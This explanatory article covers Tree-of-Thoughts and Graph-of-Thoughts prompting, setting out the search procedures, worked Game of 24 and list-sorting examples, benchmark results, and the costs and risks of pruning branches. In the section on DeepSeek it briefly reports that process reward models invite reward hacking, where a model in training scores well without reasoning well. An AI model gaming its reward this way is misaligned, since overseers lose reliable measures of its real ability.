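# Tree-of-Thoughts and Graph-of-Thoughts prompting, and whether pruning their branches is practical

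## From a single chain of reasoning to a search over many

Tree of Thoughts and Graph of Thoughts are methods for making a large language model follow several lines of reasoning on one problem at once. In both, an ordinary computer program prompts the model for partial solutions, obtains a score for each, and selects which to extend and which to drop. In the graph version, the program can also merge several partial solutions into one. Yao, Yu and colleagues' *Tree of Thoughts* and Long's *Large Language Model Guided Tree-of-Thought* independently introduced the tree version in May 2023, and Besta, Blach and colleagues' *Graph of Thoughts* added the graph version that August. All three papers respond to a weakness in how language models produce text.

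### How one wrong step spoils an answer

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given everything written so far, the model computes a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one according to those probabilities and appends it, and the computation starts again on the longer text. The probability of a passage x of n tokens is therefore a product:

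p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

In a single chain of reasoning, no step revises an earlier one. If line two contains a wrong sum, line three builds on it as if it were right. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* that the models of that time had "no mechanism to correct their own errors", and Long describes how a minor error grows as more tokens follow it. If each step is right 95% of the time and wrong steps are never repaired, a ten-step solution succeeds only about 60% of the time.

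Yao and colleagues measured how early a chain of reasoning can fail. They used the Game of 24, in which the player makes 24 from four given numbers, using each once, with the four arithmetic operations. For example, 4, 9, 10 and 13 give (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) = 24. Around 60% of GPT-4's step-by-step solutions could no longer reach 24 after the first step, which is three words such as "4 + 9".

### Writing out steps and sampling more than once

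Those step-by-step solutions came from *chain-of-thought prompting*. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few worked examples before each question so that the model would write intermediate steps before answering. In one question, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model wrongly answered 27 when the example gave only an answer, but when the example included worked steps, it wrote 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9.

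The content of the steps seems to matter, not just the extra output. When Wei and colleagues had the model print a row of dots instead of the steps, accuracy was about the same as with no steps. The model still produces a single chain, though, and one mistake can make its answer wrong. The team read 50 chains that had led one model to a wrong answer, and 46% of them were almost correct, with errors such as a miscalculation or one missing step.

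Sampling several chains is one way around such slips. The software picks tokens partly by chance, so the same question yields different chains on different runs. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced *self-consistency*, a method that samples many chains independently and takes the most common final answer. If two of three chains about a woman who sells eggs end at $18 and the third ends at another sum, the method returns $18. On GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems assembled by Cobbe's team, sampling 40 chains instead of one raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4%. The vote only works where answers can match, so it suits a number or a multiple-choice letter better than an essay.

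*Best-of-N* replaces the vote with a scorer. The system samples N complete solutions and returns the one that the scorer rates highest. Cobbe and colleagues set N at 100 and trained a second model, a verifier, to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. The gain was about as large as that from using a model thirty times the size. Beyond 400 solutions per problem, however, accuracy began to fall. The team's explanation was that a large enough set of candidates contains some wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly. Any method that relies on a scorer to choose among branches carries the same risk.

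Self-consistency and best-of-N generate every chain to the end, including chains that go wrong in the first line. They also cannot take a promising beginning and try several ways of continuing it.

### Search over partial solutions

Searching among partial solutions is much older than language models. Starting in the 1950s, Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon described problem solving as a search through a space of possibilities, represented as a tree. Yao and colleagues based their framework on that work.

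The Game of 24 illustrates the terms. The root of the tree is the original problem, here the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13. Every *node* (or state) is a partial solution, consisting of the problem and the steps so far on one path. The step 13 − 9 = 4 leads to a node with 4, 4 and 10 left to use. From there, 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24 finishes the game. Each step is a *thought*, whose size depends on the task. It is an equation in this game, a word in a crossword, and perhaps a plan for the paragraphs in an essay. The number of steps is the *depth*, T, which is 3 in this game. The number of new thoughts proposed at each node is the *branching factor*, k. There are six pairs of numbers to start from and six ways to combine each pair, so there are up to 36 first steps. Each first step allows up to 18 second steps, and each of those allows up to 6 third steps, so even this small puzzle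 has up to 3,888 complete sequences.

A program can search such a tree in different orders. *Breadth-first search* goes level by level, examining all first steps before any second step. Since a full level is often too large to keep, the program may keep only a *beam*, the b best nodes of each level. *Depth-first search* follows one path until it finishes or gets stuck, then *backtracks* to an earlier node to try another continuation. Many later systems use Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates a node's value by averaging the results of sampled continuations.

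*Pruning* a node means deciding not to extend it any further in this run. A program can still find a correct answer after pruning a good node. For example, if it discards 13 − 9 = 4, it can still reach 24 through (9 + 10 − 13) × 4, which starts with a different step. The serious error is a *false prune*, in which the program removes the last remaining branch that could have led to a correct answer.

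The 2023 papers gave a language model jobs that hand-written rules or specially trained networks used to do. In Yao and colleagues' version, the same model proposes the next thoughts from a node (as the *generator*) and, under a different prompt, scores the nodes (as the *evaluator*). The user chooses the size of a thought and the order of search. Long tested the idea on Sudoku, where a plain program can do the evaluator's job by checking the rules. A controller sends the search back when a board breaks a rule, and can also do so when the search has continued too long from a valid board without finding a solution. In the graphs of Besta and colleagues, a new thought may draw on several earlier ones, so a model can sort the pieces of a long list separately and then merge them.

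How well these methods work depends heavily on the evaluator. In their survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) judge tree search most effective on tasks where a finished solution can be reliably verified, for example with a numeric check or software tests. Such checks are of limited use, however, for deciding whether to continue from a partial solution.

### What reasoning models changed

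The 2023 frameworks assumed that a model could not go back and correct its own errors. That assumption weakened in September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely known *reasoning model*, meaning a language model trained to write a long chain of reasoning, with checks and restarts, before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reinforcement learning (training by reward) taught o1 to correct mistakes and to switch approach when the current one fails. On the 2024 AIME, a hard American high-school mathematics exam, the older GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average and o1 solved 74% with one chain per problem. A majority vote over 64 chains raised that to 83%, and picking among 1,000 chains with a learned scorer raised it to 93%. Most of the improvement over GPT-4o therefore came from the single chain, though sampling 1,000 chains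 added another 19 points.

*DeepSeek-R1*, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made the recipe public in January 2025. In the first stage, the team rewarded a model only for correct final answers in the required format, not for its reasoning. During training, the chains grew longer and began to include checks and alternative approaches. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent. Accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and self-consistency raised it to 86.7%.

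DeepSeek had also tried Monte Carlo tree search and *process reward models*, which score the individual steps of a solution. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that the team gave up on tree search partly because the model meant to guide it was hard to train. The team gave up on process reward models because a single step is hard to define in general reasoning and hard to judge. These models also invite reward hacking, where the model being trained finds ways to score well without reasoning well. Both failures occurred in training a model, so they do not show that search with a finished model fails. But a program that prunes branches must also judge half-finished work, which DeepSeek found difficult.

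Experiments differ on whether a reasoning model can recover when its chain of reasoning goes wrong. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, damaged the chains of nine open models at five points, for example by inserting a wrong step or an invented fact, and sampled eight continuations from each damaged chain. Most continuations still reached the right answer in the majority of settings. Early damage did more harm than late damage, and recovery could lengthen a chain by more than 200%.

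*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found much weaker recovery. The researchers gave a model a nearly finished solution to an AIME problem as its opening step, either intact or with the resulting number changed by 1 or 10. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 got 94.8% right after the intact opening and 28.5% after the altered one. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 71.4% and 37.0%. Differences in design probably explain part of the gap between the two studies. Von Recum's team kept only problems that all nine models had already solved, and mostly damaged one step, while Liao's altered text looked like completed work on a hard question. People are more likely to use a search on hard questions, so Liao's result is probably more relevant here, though it comes from two fairly small models.

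Pruning by reading the text is further complicated because a visible mistake is weaker evidence against a branch than it was in 2023, and how much weaker depends on the model. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports tests in which errors were planted in the chains of several DeepSeek-R1 models on grade-school problems. In 55% to 78% of cases, the final answer was correct although the error remained in the chain. The models openly corrected the error in under 6% of cases, whereas the small model Qwen3-4B openly recovered in 42.7% of cases on the same kind of problem. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), models continuing from altered text made repairs mid-chain 27% of the time.

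A model that backtracks within a single long chain can also lose track of earlier states. In a Sudoku example from *BeyondBench* (2025), the ordinary version of Qwen3-4B filled 12 of 45 empty cells and had no way to undo an error. The reasoning version filled 28, tried to backtrack, and then lost track of the board. This is only one puzzle and a small model. However, an outside program like Long's avoids the problem because it stores each earlier board exactly and can easily return to one.

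Many systems now use several lines of reasoning without a tree. They generate *parallel chains*, which are complete reasoning chains produced side by side for one question, with no shared intermediate nodes. Google's Deep Think mode is a commercial example of parallel reasoning. *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* (Doshi, 2025) describes the mode as exploring several hypotheses at once, but does not explain whether or how the lines of reasoning interact. In systems with parallel chains, pruning means stopping a chain before it finishes.

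### What a branch costs

A search uses compute on every branch it opens, whether or not the branch contributes to the answer. With the short chains of 2022, a wasted branch was a few sentences long. A reasoning model may generate thousands of tokens on one, so dropping weak branches early has become more attractive. To do so, the program needs a *confidence signal*, meaning any number that can be read as the chance that a branch will succeed. This number can come from the model's own token probabilities or from a separately trained scorer.

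Pruning a branch saves the text the model would otherwise have gone on to write. It therefore saves the most near the start, but that is also when there is the least text to judge. Judging a branch takes compute too, and an evaluator that needs another long model call can cancel the saving.

There is some evidence that a chain's first step helps predict whether its final answer will be right. Liao and colleagues cut chains off after the first step, forced an answer, and found that its correctness correlated with that of the final answer at 0.60. But they judged correctness using known answers, which a running system doesn't have. The substitute that takes the least compute, the model's own probability for each chain, did poorly in an older test. When Wang and colleagues weighted each chain's vote by its length-adjusted probability, PaLM scored 74.1% on GSM8K, against 74.4% for the plain vote,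 because the chains' probabilities were so close together. Pruning is practical only if some signal takes little enough compute, and is accurate early enough, for a program to drop most of its branches and still keep one that leads to the right answer.

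## Tree of Thoughts: the method and its first tests

In Yao and colleagues' version of Tree of Thoughts, the confidence signal is the language model's own written judgment of a partial solution. The method needs no extra training, but anyone applying it to a new kind of problem must choose how to split a solution into thoughts, how to generate them, how to evaluate the resulting nodes, and how to search.

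### The four design choices

A thought should be small enough for the model to produce several varied and promising versions of it, yet large enough for an evaluator to tell whether it helps. A whole book is usually too big and a single token too small. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting leaves the model to divide its reasoning into steps, but Tree of Thoughts must set the division in advance so that the program can stop the model after each thought and score it.

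Tree of Thoughts generates thoughts in two ways. The program can send the same prompt k times for k independent samples, which suits large thoughts, such as an essay plan, because two samples will rarely be the same. Independent samples of short thoughts would often repeat each other, so for these the program has the model list several different proposals in one response. The model writes each proposal with the earlier ones in context, which helps it avoid duplicates.

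The evaluator can score nodes separately or compare them. To score a single node, the model reasons briefly about it and ends with a number from 1 to 10 or a label such as "sure", "likely" or "impossible", which the program converts into a number. This reasoning combines quick trials with general knowledge. Trials mainly help to confirm good nodes. If 5, 5 and 14 are left in the Game of 24, for example, the model can check that 5 + 5 + 14 makes 24. General knowledge helps to rule out bad nodes, for example because 1, 2 and 3 are too small to reach 24 or because no word begins with "tzxc".

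When a quality such as the coherence of a passage is hard to score in isolation, the program shows the model all the candidates together and has it vote for the most promising one. With either kind of evaluation, the program can repeat the call several times and combine the results, which uses more compute but reduces noise.

For the search itself, Yao and colleagues tried breadth-first and depth-first search and left more advanced algorithms to later work.

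### Where each search prunes

The breadth-first version takes a problem x, a number of steps T, a branching factor k and a beam width b. It runs as follows:

1. Start with a set S₀ that contains only the problem x.
2. At each step t, from 1 to T, have the generator propose k next thoughts from every node in Sₜ₋₁. Adding each thought to its node gives a set of up to b × k candidates.
3. Have the evaluator score every candidate.
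4. Keep the b candidates with the highest scores as Sₜ, and discard the others.
5. After step T, take the highest-scoring node and have the model write the final answer from it.

The program prunes by rank in line 4. It keeps the top b candidates and discards the rest, so it can discard good candidates or keep hopeless ones. It never revisits a discarded node. Pruning reduces the work at the next step, when the generator and evaluator have fewer nodes to process.

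The depth-first version is a procedure that calls itself. Given a node s at step t, it does the following:

1. If t is greater than T, have the model write a final answer from s, and record it.
2. Otherwise, have the generator propose k next thoughts from s, and sort them with the most promising first.
3. Score the first resulting node. If the score is above a threshold, run the whole procedure on that node at step t + 1.
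4. If the score is at or below the threshold, skip the node and everything that would have grown from it.
5. Go on to the next candidate. When none is left, return to the parent of s.

Here the search prunes in line 4, comparing each candidate with a fixed standard instead of with the other candidates. It may therefore prune every candidate or none, and its running time is hard to predict.

Neither procedure includes a step that checks whether an answer is correct. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (2026) makes this check, called a *goal test*, a separate component and notes that some earlier versions merged it with the evaluator. The goal test is more reliable in the Game of 24, where ordinary code can verify a finished expression, while the evaluator's label on an unfinished node is a prediction.

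### A game worked through

The game 4, 9, 10, 13 has three steps, so T = 3. Yao and colleagues used breadth-first search with b = 5 and had the model label each candidate three times as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The branching factor depended on how many candidate steps the model listed. The table below shows four possible first steps, with labels that a competent evaluator might give after a few trials. They are illustrations, not GPT-4's actual output.

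| First step | Numbers left | Quick trials | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | (10 − 4) × 4 = 24 | sure |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | (13 − 9) × 6 = 24 | sure |
| 9 + 10 = 19 | 4, 13, 19 | 4 + 13 + 19 = 36; 19 + 13 − 4 = 28 | maybe |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | 10 + 13 + 13 = 36; (13 − 10) × 13 = 39 | impossible |

The last label is right, since no combination of 10, 13 and 13 gives 24. The third node (4, 13, 19) is better than its label, because (19 − 13) × 4 = 24, but none of the trials found it. Suppose the model lists eight first steps and the evaluator labels two "sure", four "maybe" and two "impossible". The program keeps the two "sure" nodes and three of the "maybe" nodes. If it discards 4, 13, 19, it loses a route to the answer, but the two "sure" nodes still lead to 24, so this is not a false prune.

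In the second step, the program extends all five survivors. From 4, 4, 10, the step 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6, which the evaluator can label "sure" because 4 × 6 = 24. The step 4 + 4 = 8 leaves 8 and 10, and no single operation on those gives 24. Evaluation is much easier than at the first level, since only one operation remains. From 6, 9, 13, the step 13 − 9 = 4 also leaves 4 and 6. A tree stores this as a separate node because different steps led to it, so the same position can occupy two of the five places in the beam.

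The third step is 4 × 6 = 24. The model then writes out the expression (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) = 24.

### The Game of 24 results

Yao and colleagues ran the tests on GPT-4 from 5 to 16 May 2023. They took the puzzles from a website that lists 1,362 puzzles in order of how long people take to solve them, and used numbers 901 to 1,000, which are relatively hard.

| Method | Games solved | Generated tokens per game | Cost per game |
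|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7.3% | | |
| Chain of thought | 4.0% | | |
| Self-consistency, 100 chains | 9.0% | | |
| Direct answer, up to 10 revisions | 27% | | |
| Direct answer, best of 100 | 33% | 1,800 | $0.13 |
| Chain of thought, best of 100 | 49% | 6,700 | $0.47 |
| Tree, b = 1 | 45% | | |
| Tree, b = 5 | 74% | 5,500 | $0.74 |

The best-of-100 rows are more informative than the widely quoted comparison of 4% against 74%, which sets one short chain against a search that generated about 80 times as much text. In those rows, a game counts as solved if any of the 100 attempts is correct, which is realistic here because a program can check every attempt. Chains solved 49% of the games by that measure. The tree solved 74% with somewhat fewer generated tokens, and a tree that kept only one node per level nearly matched the 100 chains.

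Self-consistency did poorly on the same kind of samples. In about half of the games, at least one of GPT-4's 100 chains was right, but correct answers were usually too rare to win the vote, so the majority answer was right in only 9% of games.

The tree's reported cost is inconsistent with its token counts. According to Yao and colleagues, it used fewer generated tokens and fewer prompt tokens (1,400 against 2,200) than the 100 chains on the same model, yet cost 57% more. The prompt count is probably wrong. In *Heuristic Classification of Thoughts Prompting (HCoT)*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reran the breadth-first search with b = 5 on the newer GPT-4o. Their run used about 5,300 generated tokens per game, close to the original figure, but about 20,000 prompt tokens. A tree makes many short calls, and each must repeat the instructions and examples. Counting only the generated text therefore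 makes the method look cheaper than it is.

### Creative writing

In the second task, GPT-4 received four random sentences and had to write a coherent passage of four paragraphs, each ending with one of those sentences. The tree had two levels. GPT-4 wrote five plans and voted five times on which was best, then wrote five passages from the winning plan and voted again. The program thus pruned four of the five plans before GPT-4 wrote any passages from them.

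Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the coherence of 100 passages from each method on a scale of 1 to 10. The average was 7.56 for Tree of Thoughts, 6.93 for chain of thought and 6.19 for direct answers. Some team members then compared pairs of passages from Tree of Thoughts and chain of thought, without knowing which method had produced which. They preferred the Tree of Thoughts passage in 41 pairs and the chain-of-thought passage in 21, and found the other 38 pairs similarly coherent. The human comparison matters more, because GPT-4 was grading passages it had already selected.

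A simpler method did about as well. When the model revised one direct answer up to five times, the average score rose from 6.19 to 7.67, slightly above the tree's score. Revising the tree's passages raised their average to 7.91. A passage from the tree cost $0.32, compared with $0.07 for one from a chain of thought. For this task, then, revision helped, but the results give little reason to prefer a branching search to revision alone.

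### Crosswords, with and without pruning

The crosswords were the hardest of the three tasks and the only one in which the researchers switched pruning off. Each puzzle is a 5 × 5 grid of letters with five clues across and five down. The researchers ran depth-first search on 20 of them.

At each node, the program turned the words already on the board into letter constraints for the remaining clues. It then prompted GPT-4 five times for words to fill in next, with a confidence level for each, and combined the responses into one ranked list. The evaluator examined every unfilled clue. If it judged any of them impossible to fill, the program pruned the node and returned to its parent. After at most 100 steps, the program returned the explored board with the most words, or the earliest such board in a tie.

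| Version | Correct letters | Correct words | Solved games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 38.7% | 14% | 0% |
| Chain of thought | 40.6% | 15.6% | 1% |
| Tree | 78% | 60% | 20% |
| Tree, best board reached | 82.4% | 67.5% | 35% |
| Tree without pruning | 65.4% | 41.5% | 5% |
| Tree without backtracking | 54.6% | 20% | 5% |

Without pruning, word accuracy fell from 60% to 41.5%, and the number of solved games fell from four to one. This happened because a search limited to 100 steps spends most of them filling in bad boards if it never abandons them. Backtracking mattered even more. Word accuracy was only 20% in a version that kept filling in the most promising clue and could overwrite words but not return to an earlier board.

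Part of the gap comes from the rule for choosing which board to return. The unpruned search reached correct solutions to four games but returned only one of them. Without pruning, many wrong boards become deep, so depth is a poor guide to quality. The pruned search reached solutions to seven games and returned four, so its relative advantage is smaller in solutions reached (seven to four) than in solutions returned (four to one).

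Pruning also removed correct solutions. The pruned search failed to solve, within its 100 steps, three of the four games that the unpruned search solved at some point. If both searches received the same proposals, the pruned one would visit the same nodes in the same order but skip some, so it would reach any given solution at least as early unless it had cut the branch that led there. Proposals vary from run to run, but wrongly pruned branches are the most likely explanation for most of these three failures.

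The evaluator sometimes judged a word impossible even when the finished board was correct. Yao and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 may not recognize some of the rare and obsolete words in small crosswords. For example, it took "agend", an old form of "agendum", for a misspelling of "agenda". Labelling the node several times would not correct such an error, since the model would fail to recognize the word every time. The pruning rule makes the problem worse, because one clue wrongly labelled "impossible" is enough to discard the board. The team suggested looking words up in an outside source.

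On these puzzles, pruning helped more than it hurt, given a fixed number of steps and this way of picking the final board. With only 20 games, though, a difference of three could easily be due to chance.

### Which part does the work

To separate the effects of generation and evaluation, the team replaced GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5 in one role at a time, again on the Game of 24:

| | GPT-4 evaluates | GPT-3.5 evaluates |
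|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4 generates** | 74% | 64% |
| **GPT-3.5 generates** | 31% | 19% |

A weaker evaluator lowered the score by 10 to 12 points and a weaker generator by 43 to 45, so the bottleneck in this game is proposing good steps. This is encouraging for pruning, since it suggests that a weaker, cheaper model can judge steps without ruining the search. But the beam kept five nodes per level, so a good node could rank fifth and survive. The result might be quite different if the beam kept only one node per level (b = 1), or if the problem had only one route to the answer.

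Tree of Thoughts improved accuracy only slightly on easier tasks. Yao and colleagues tried 100 questions from GSM8K and 100 from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions whose answers require combining several facts. As with creative writing, GPT-4 generated five strategies and voted on them, then generated five solutions and voted again. Accuracy was 86% with chain of thought and 90% with the tree on GSM8K, and 82% and 83% on StrategyQA. The team attributed the small gain on GSM8K to GPT-4's already high accuracy, and the one on StrategyQA to missing knowledge, which a search over the model's own ideas cannot supply.

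The team estimated that a tree might need 5 to 100 times as many generated tokens as a chain of thought, and recommended trees only for problems on which chain-of-thought prompting does poorly. They also noted that their program could have saved tokens by stopping as soon as it found a solution and by shrinking the beam when some of its nodes were "impossible".

In an early outside assessment, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated how much additional training compute would produce the same improvement as various techniques. For chain-of-thought prompting, they found a gain equivalent to more than nine times the training compute on many benchmarks, at about 10 times the running cost. They estimated that Tree of Thoughts costs about 100 times as much to run as a plain answer, but found too little data to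 estimate its gain.

### Limits of the 2023 tests

Yao and colleagues picked three tasks that GPT-4 found hard and that require planning or search. That choice is reasonable for demonstrating a method, but the results therefore do not show its typical benefit. The Game of 24 suits a tree especially well because it divides naturally into only three steps, and the size of the numbers often reveals that a position is hopeless.

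A later analysis, *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (2026), supports this. It measured the *width* of the game's puzzles, a concept from classical planning. Width is roughly the number of facts a program must check together to decide whether a state is new enough to keep. The average was 1.74 and no puzzle exceeded 3, which is low. A search based on this idea could prune 88.2% of states on average, but few real problems come with evidence that most of their branches are safe to discard.

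The puzzles are also easy for conventional software, which can try every sequence of operations, and specialized programs already solved the crosswords. Both tasks were a way to study how a language model searches.

The samples were small. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 82% for 74 successes in 100 games, and from about 8% to 42% for 4 crosswords solved out of 20. The Game of 24 result is still clear, but the crossword ablation is not. The tests also used only models from OpenAI's GPT series.

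### Later reruns

Researchers have since repeated the Game of 24 test many times, with very different results. In *MDToC* (2025), which uses Tree of Thoughts as a baseline, GPT-4o mini solved 56% of the games with Tree of Thoughts and 3% with chain of thought, while GPT-4o solved 88% and 9%. The paper also lists Tree of Thoughts scores of 19% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 74% for GPT-4 Turbo. These exactly match the 2023 figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they may have been copied rather than produced by new runs.

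Lin and colleagues ran the largest rerun, testing all 1,362 games instead of 100. GPT-4o solved 55.7% with the tree and 9.5% with chain of thought. Their set includes the easy games, so the score should be higher than on the 100 harder ones, but it is far below the 88% that *MDToC* reports for a model of the same name. Details of the setup evidently matter a great deal. One is the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. When Lin and colleagues raised it from 0.7 to 1.0, the tree's success rate dropped to 45.4%.

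*Chain or tree?* (2025) found a much smaller advantage for the tree. On 100 randomly chosen games, direct answers succeeded in 17%, chain of thought in 28% and the tree in 36%. The tree still beat chain of thought, as it did in 2023, but by 8 points instead of 70.

Prompts and answer formats probably account for some of this spread. *ReasonBENCH* (Potamitis, Klein and Arora, 2025) reimplemented ten reasoning strategies under common conditions and ran each one repeatedly on GPT-4.1 nano, a small model. Clearer prompts and more lenient answer parsing raised the average score across several benchmarks from 40.7% to 50.6% for breadth-first Tree of Thoughts and from 27.6% to 39.8% for chain of thought. A badly written baseline can exaggerate the benefit of search by several points.

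"Tree of Thoughts" can also refer to a popular prompt that involves no search. It tells the model to imagine three experts who each write down a step, compare notes and drop out when they notice a mistake. The model does this in a single response, with no program to store or prune nodes, so results for this prompt should not count as evidence about tree search. Lin and colleagues found that it solved 3.2% of the games, compared with 5.7% for direct answers. On a set of 250 problems about inferring rules for lists of numbers, it lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 76.0% to 54.4%.

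Some later methods search more efficiently. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) solved 81% of its games with 15,300 tokens per game, fewer than Tree of Thoughts used in the same comparison. Others avoid most of the search. When Lin and colleagues gave GPT-4o six common solution patterns, such as (a − b) × (c + d), it solved 32.5% of the games and generated about a quarter as many tokens as Tree of Thoughts.

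### The same puzzles without a tree

Reasoning models can backtrack within a single chain, so an outside program is no longer the only way to search. The first reasoning models were still erratic at this game. Rahman tested o1 around the start of 2025 for *Large Language Models in Numberland* (2025), putting 25 games in one prompt. The model solved 73% of an easy set but only 27% of a harder one.

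A follow-up in June 2025, *A Fragile Number Sense*, tested three newer models without letting them run code. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 86% of the easy games and 65% of the hard ones, OpenAI's o3 solved 85% and 22%, and DeepSeek-R1 solved 62% and 32%. The most common mistake was declaring a solvable game unsolvable, and a model that had done this once became more likely to do it again in later games. On the hard set, the models sometimes produced endless chains of reasoning in which arithmetic errors became more frequent. Each prompt contained 25 games, so the length of the task may partly explain these problems.

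Potamitis and colleagues, who updated their benchmark in 2026, provide the most direct comparison with 2023 because they used the same 100 games, numbers 901 to 1,000. Given a plain prompt without a search program, the models they tested scored between 0% and 95.9%, and the best did far better than GPT-4 did with a tree. They tested mostly smaller and less expensive models, such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, so 95.9% is not an upper limit for what models can do. For this puzzle, the choice of model now matters much more than the choice of search, since the different strategies, including tree search, scored only between 0.4% and 21.3% on GPT-4.1 nano.

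Even a model without long reasoning chains can come close to a perfect score if it starts from well-chosen perspectives. In *MIRAGE* (2026), a selector picks one or more perspectives for each problem, and the model reasons from those. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 99.2% of a different set of Game of 24 puzzles this way. It used an average of 1.13 perspectives per puzzle, so there was almost no branching, though the result comes from a single run.

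Searching inside the chain still uses tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that its model solved 61.8% of a broad set of competition mathematics problems with an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens per problem, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens. More text does not guarantee a better result. In tests by Potamitis and colleagues on the Game of 24, GPT-5 nano tended to solve fewer games in the runs that cost more (rank correlation −0.76 over 30 runs).

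Potamitis and colleagues also used their benchmark to measure the evaluator's effect. For three search strategies on the Game of 24, they left the search unchanged and replaced the model's evaluations with a program that correctly determines whether a position can still reach 24. The average score rose for all three, and the results varied less from run to run. In 2023, replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 as the evaluator had raised the score by 10 to 12 points, but GPT-4 still made mistakes. With a perfect evaluator, the search no longer discards good branches by mistake, although it can still fail if the generator never proposes the right step.

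## Graph of Thoughts: the method and its first tests

In a tree, each node has only one parent, so branches can't merge. If one branch contains a good first half of an essay and another a good second half, the program has to choose between them. Graph of Thoughts removes this restriction through *aggregation*, in which the model combines several earlier thoughts into one new thought.

### The formal framework

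Besta and colleagues define the framework by four parts, written (G, 𝒯, ℰ, ℛ):

- G = (V, E) is a directed graph of the reasoning so far. The vertices V are thoughts. An edge in E from t₁ to t₂ means that the program put t₁ into the prompt that produced t₂.
- 𝒯 is the set of transformations, the operations that change the graph.
- ℰ is the evaluator, which may take the whole graph into account, because some scores only make sense relative to other thoughts.
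- ℛ is the ranking function. Given a number h, it returns the h best thoughts, usually those with the highest scores.

A vertex can hold less than a tree node does, for example only a sorted eighth of a long list.

A transformation adds new vertices V⁺ and edges E⁺, and may remove old ones, V⁻ and E⁻. The graph then becomes:

V′ = (V ∪ V⁺) \ V⁻ and E′ = (E ∪ E⁺) \ E⁻

*Generation* makes k new thoughts from one thought v, with an edge from v to each, as in a tree. In *refinement*, the model rewrites v, and the graph records this as a loop from v to itself. *Aggregation* makes one new thought from v₁, …, vₖ, with an edge from each of them, so the program can split a problem, have the model solve the parts separately, and combine the results.

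A tree can partly imitate this. Each node contains every thought on its path, so a program could solve the parts one after another and merge them in the last step. But it would have to regenerate the versions of the second part under each surviving version of the first. With three versions of each of eight parts, an unpruned tree would end in 3⁸ = 6,561 branches, while a graph would need only 24 versions in total, which a program could generate in parallel.

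### The program and its fixed plan

The software has four modules. The *prompter* writes the prompts, and the *parser* extracts the useful content from the model's replies. The *scoring module* checks and scores each thought, using ordinary code, the model or a person. The *controller* selects the next step.

The controller follows a *Graph of Operations*, a fixed plan that the user writes before the run. The plan lists the operations, such as Generate, Score, KeepBest and Aggregate, and specifies which ones need output from others. A separate *Graph Reasoning State* changes throughout the run and records the finished operations and every thought with its score.

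The KeepBest operation prunes thoughts by applying the ranking function and passing on only the h best. The program stores the others but does not build on them. KeepBest selects by rank, like the beam in Tree of Thoughts, and has the same weaknesses.

In a well-built plan, KeepBest compares versions of the same part only with each other. If it ranked the versions of all parts in a single list, it could keep three versions of an easy part and none of a hard one.

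As in a tree, pruning saves work at the next step, where the model merges one version of each part instead of trying many combinations.

### Sorting a list, step by step

The main example in the 2023 paper is sorting digits from 0 to 9 with repeats. Language models of that time failed on longer lists mainly because they lost or added copies of a digit. The list 3, 1, 7, 1, 0, 7, 3, 5 is short enough to follow by hand (the attempts shown are illustrations, not real model output):

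1. Split the list into 3, 1, 7, 1 and 0, 7, 3, 5.
2. Have the model sort each part several times. For the first part, it might return 1, 1, 3, 7, then 1, 3, 7, then 1, 1, 7, 3.
3. Score each attempt by its number of errors. The three attempts score 0, 1 and 1.
4. Keep the best attempt for each part: 1, 1, 3, 7 and 0, 3, 5, 7.
5. Have the model merge these two lists several times, score the results, and keep the best: 0, 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 7, 7.

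A list of 128 numbers needs more rounds of merging. *Framework of Thoughts* (Fricke, Malberg and Groh, 2026) describes a version that splits the list into eight parts and merges neighbouring parts in three rounds, leaving four, then two, then one. Finally, the model tries to repair any remaining mistakes.

The error score is the sum of two counts. One is the number of neighbouring pairs in the output that are in the wrong order. The other is the total number of digits that are missing or extra compared with the input, counting every copy. Suppose the model returns 0, 1, 3, 5, 3, 7, 7, 7 for the eight-digit list above. One pair is in the wrong order (5 before 3), one 1 is missing and there is one 7 too many, so the score is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. A score of 0 means the output is correct.

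### The 2023 tests

Besta and colleagues tested the method with GPT-3.5 on four tasks, using 50 inputs for document merging and 100 for each of the others. They also tried Meta's Llama 2, but it was usually worse and too slow for them to collect enough samples. They compared Graph of Thoughts with direct answers, chain of thought and two trees, one with more branches per level and one with fewer branches but more levels.

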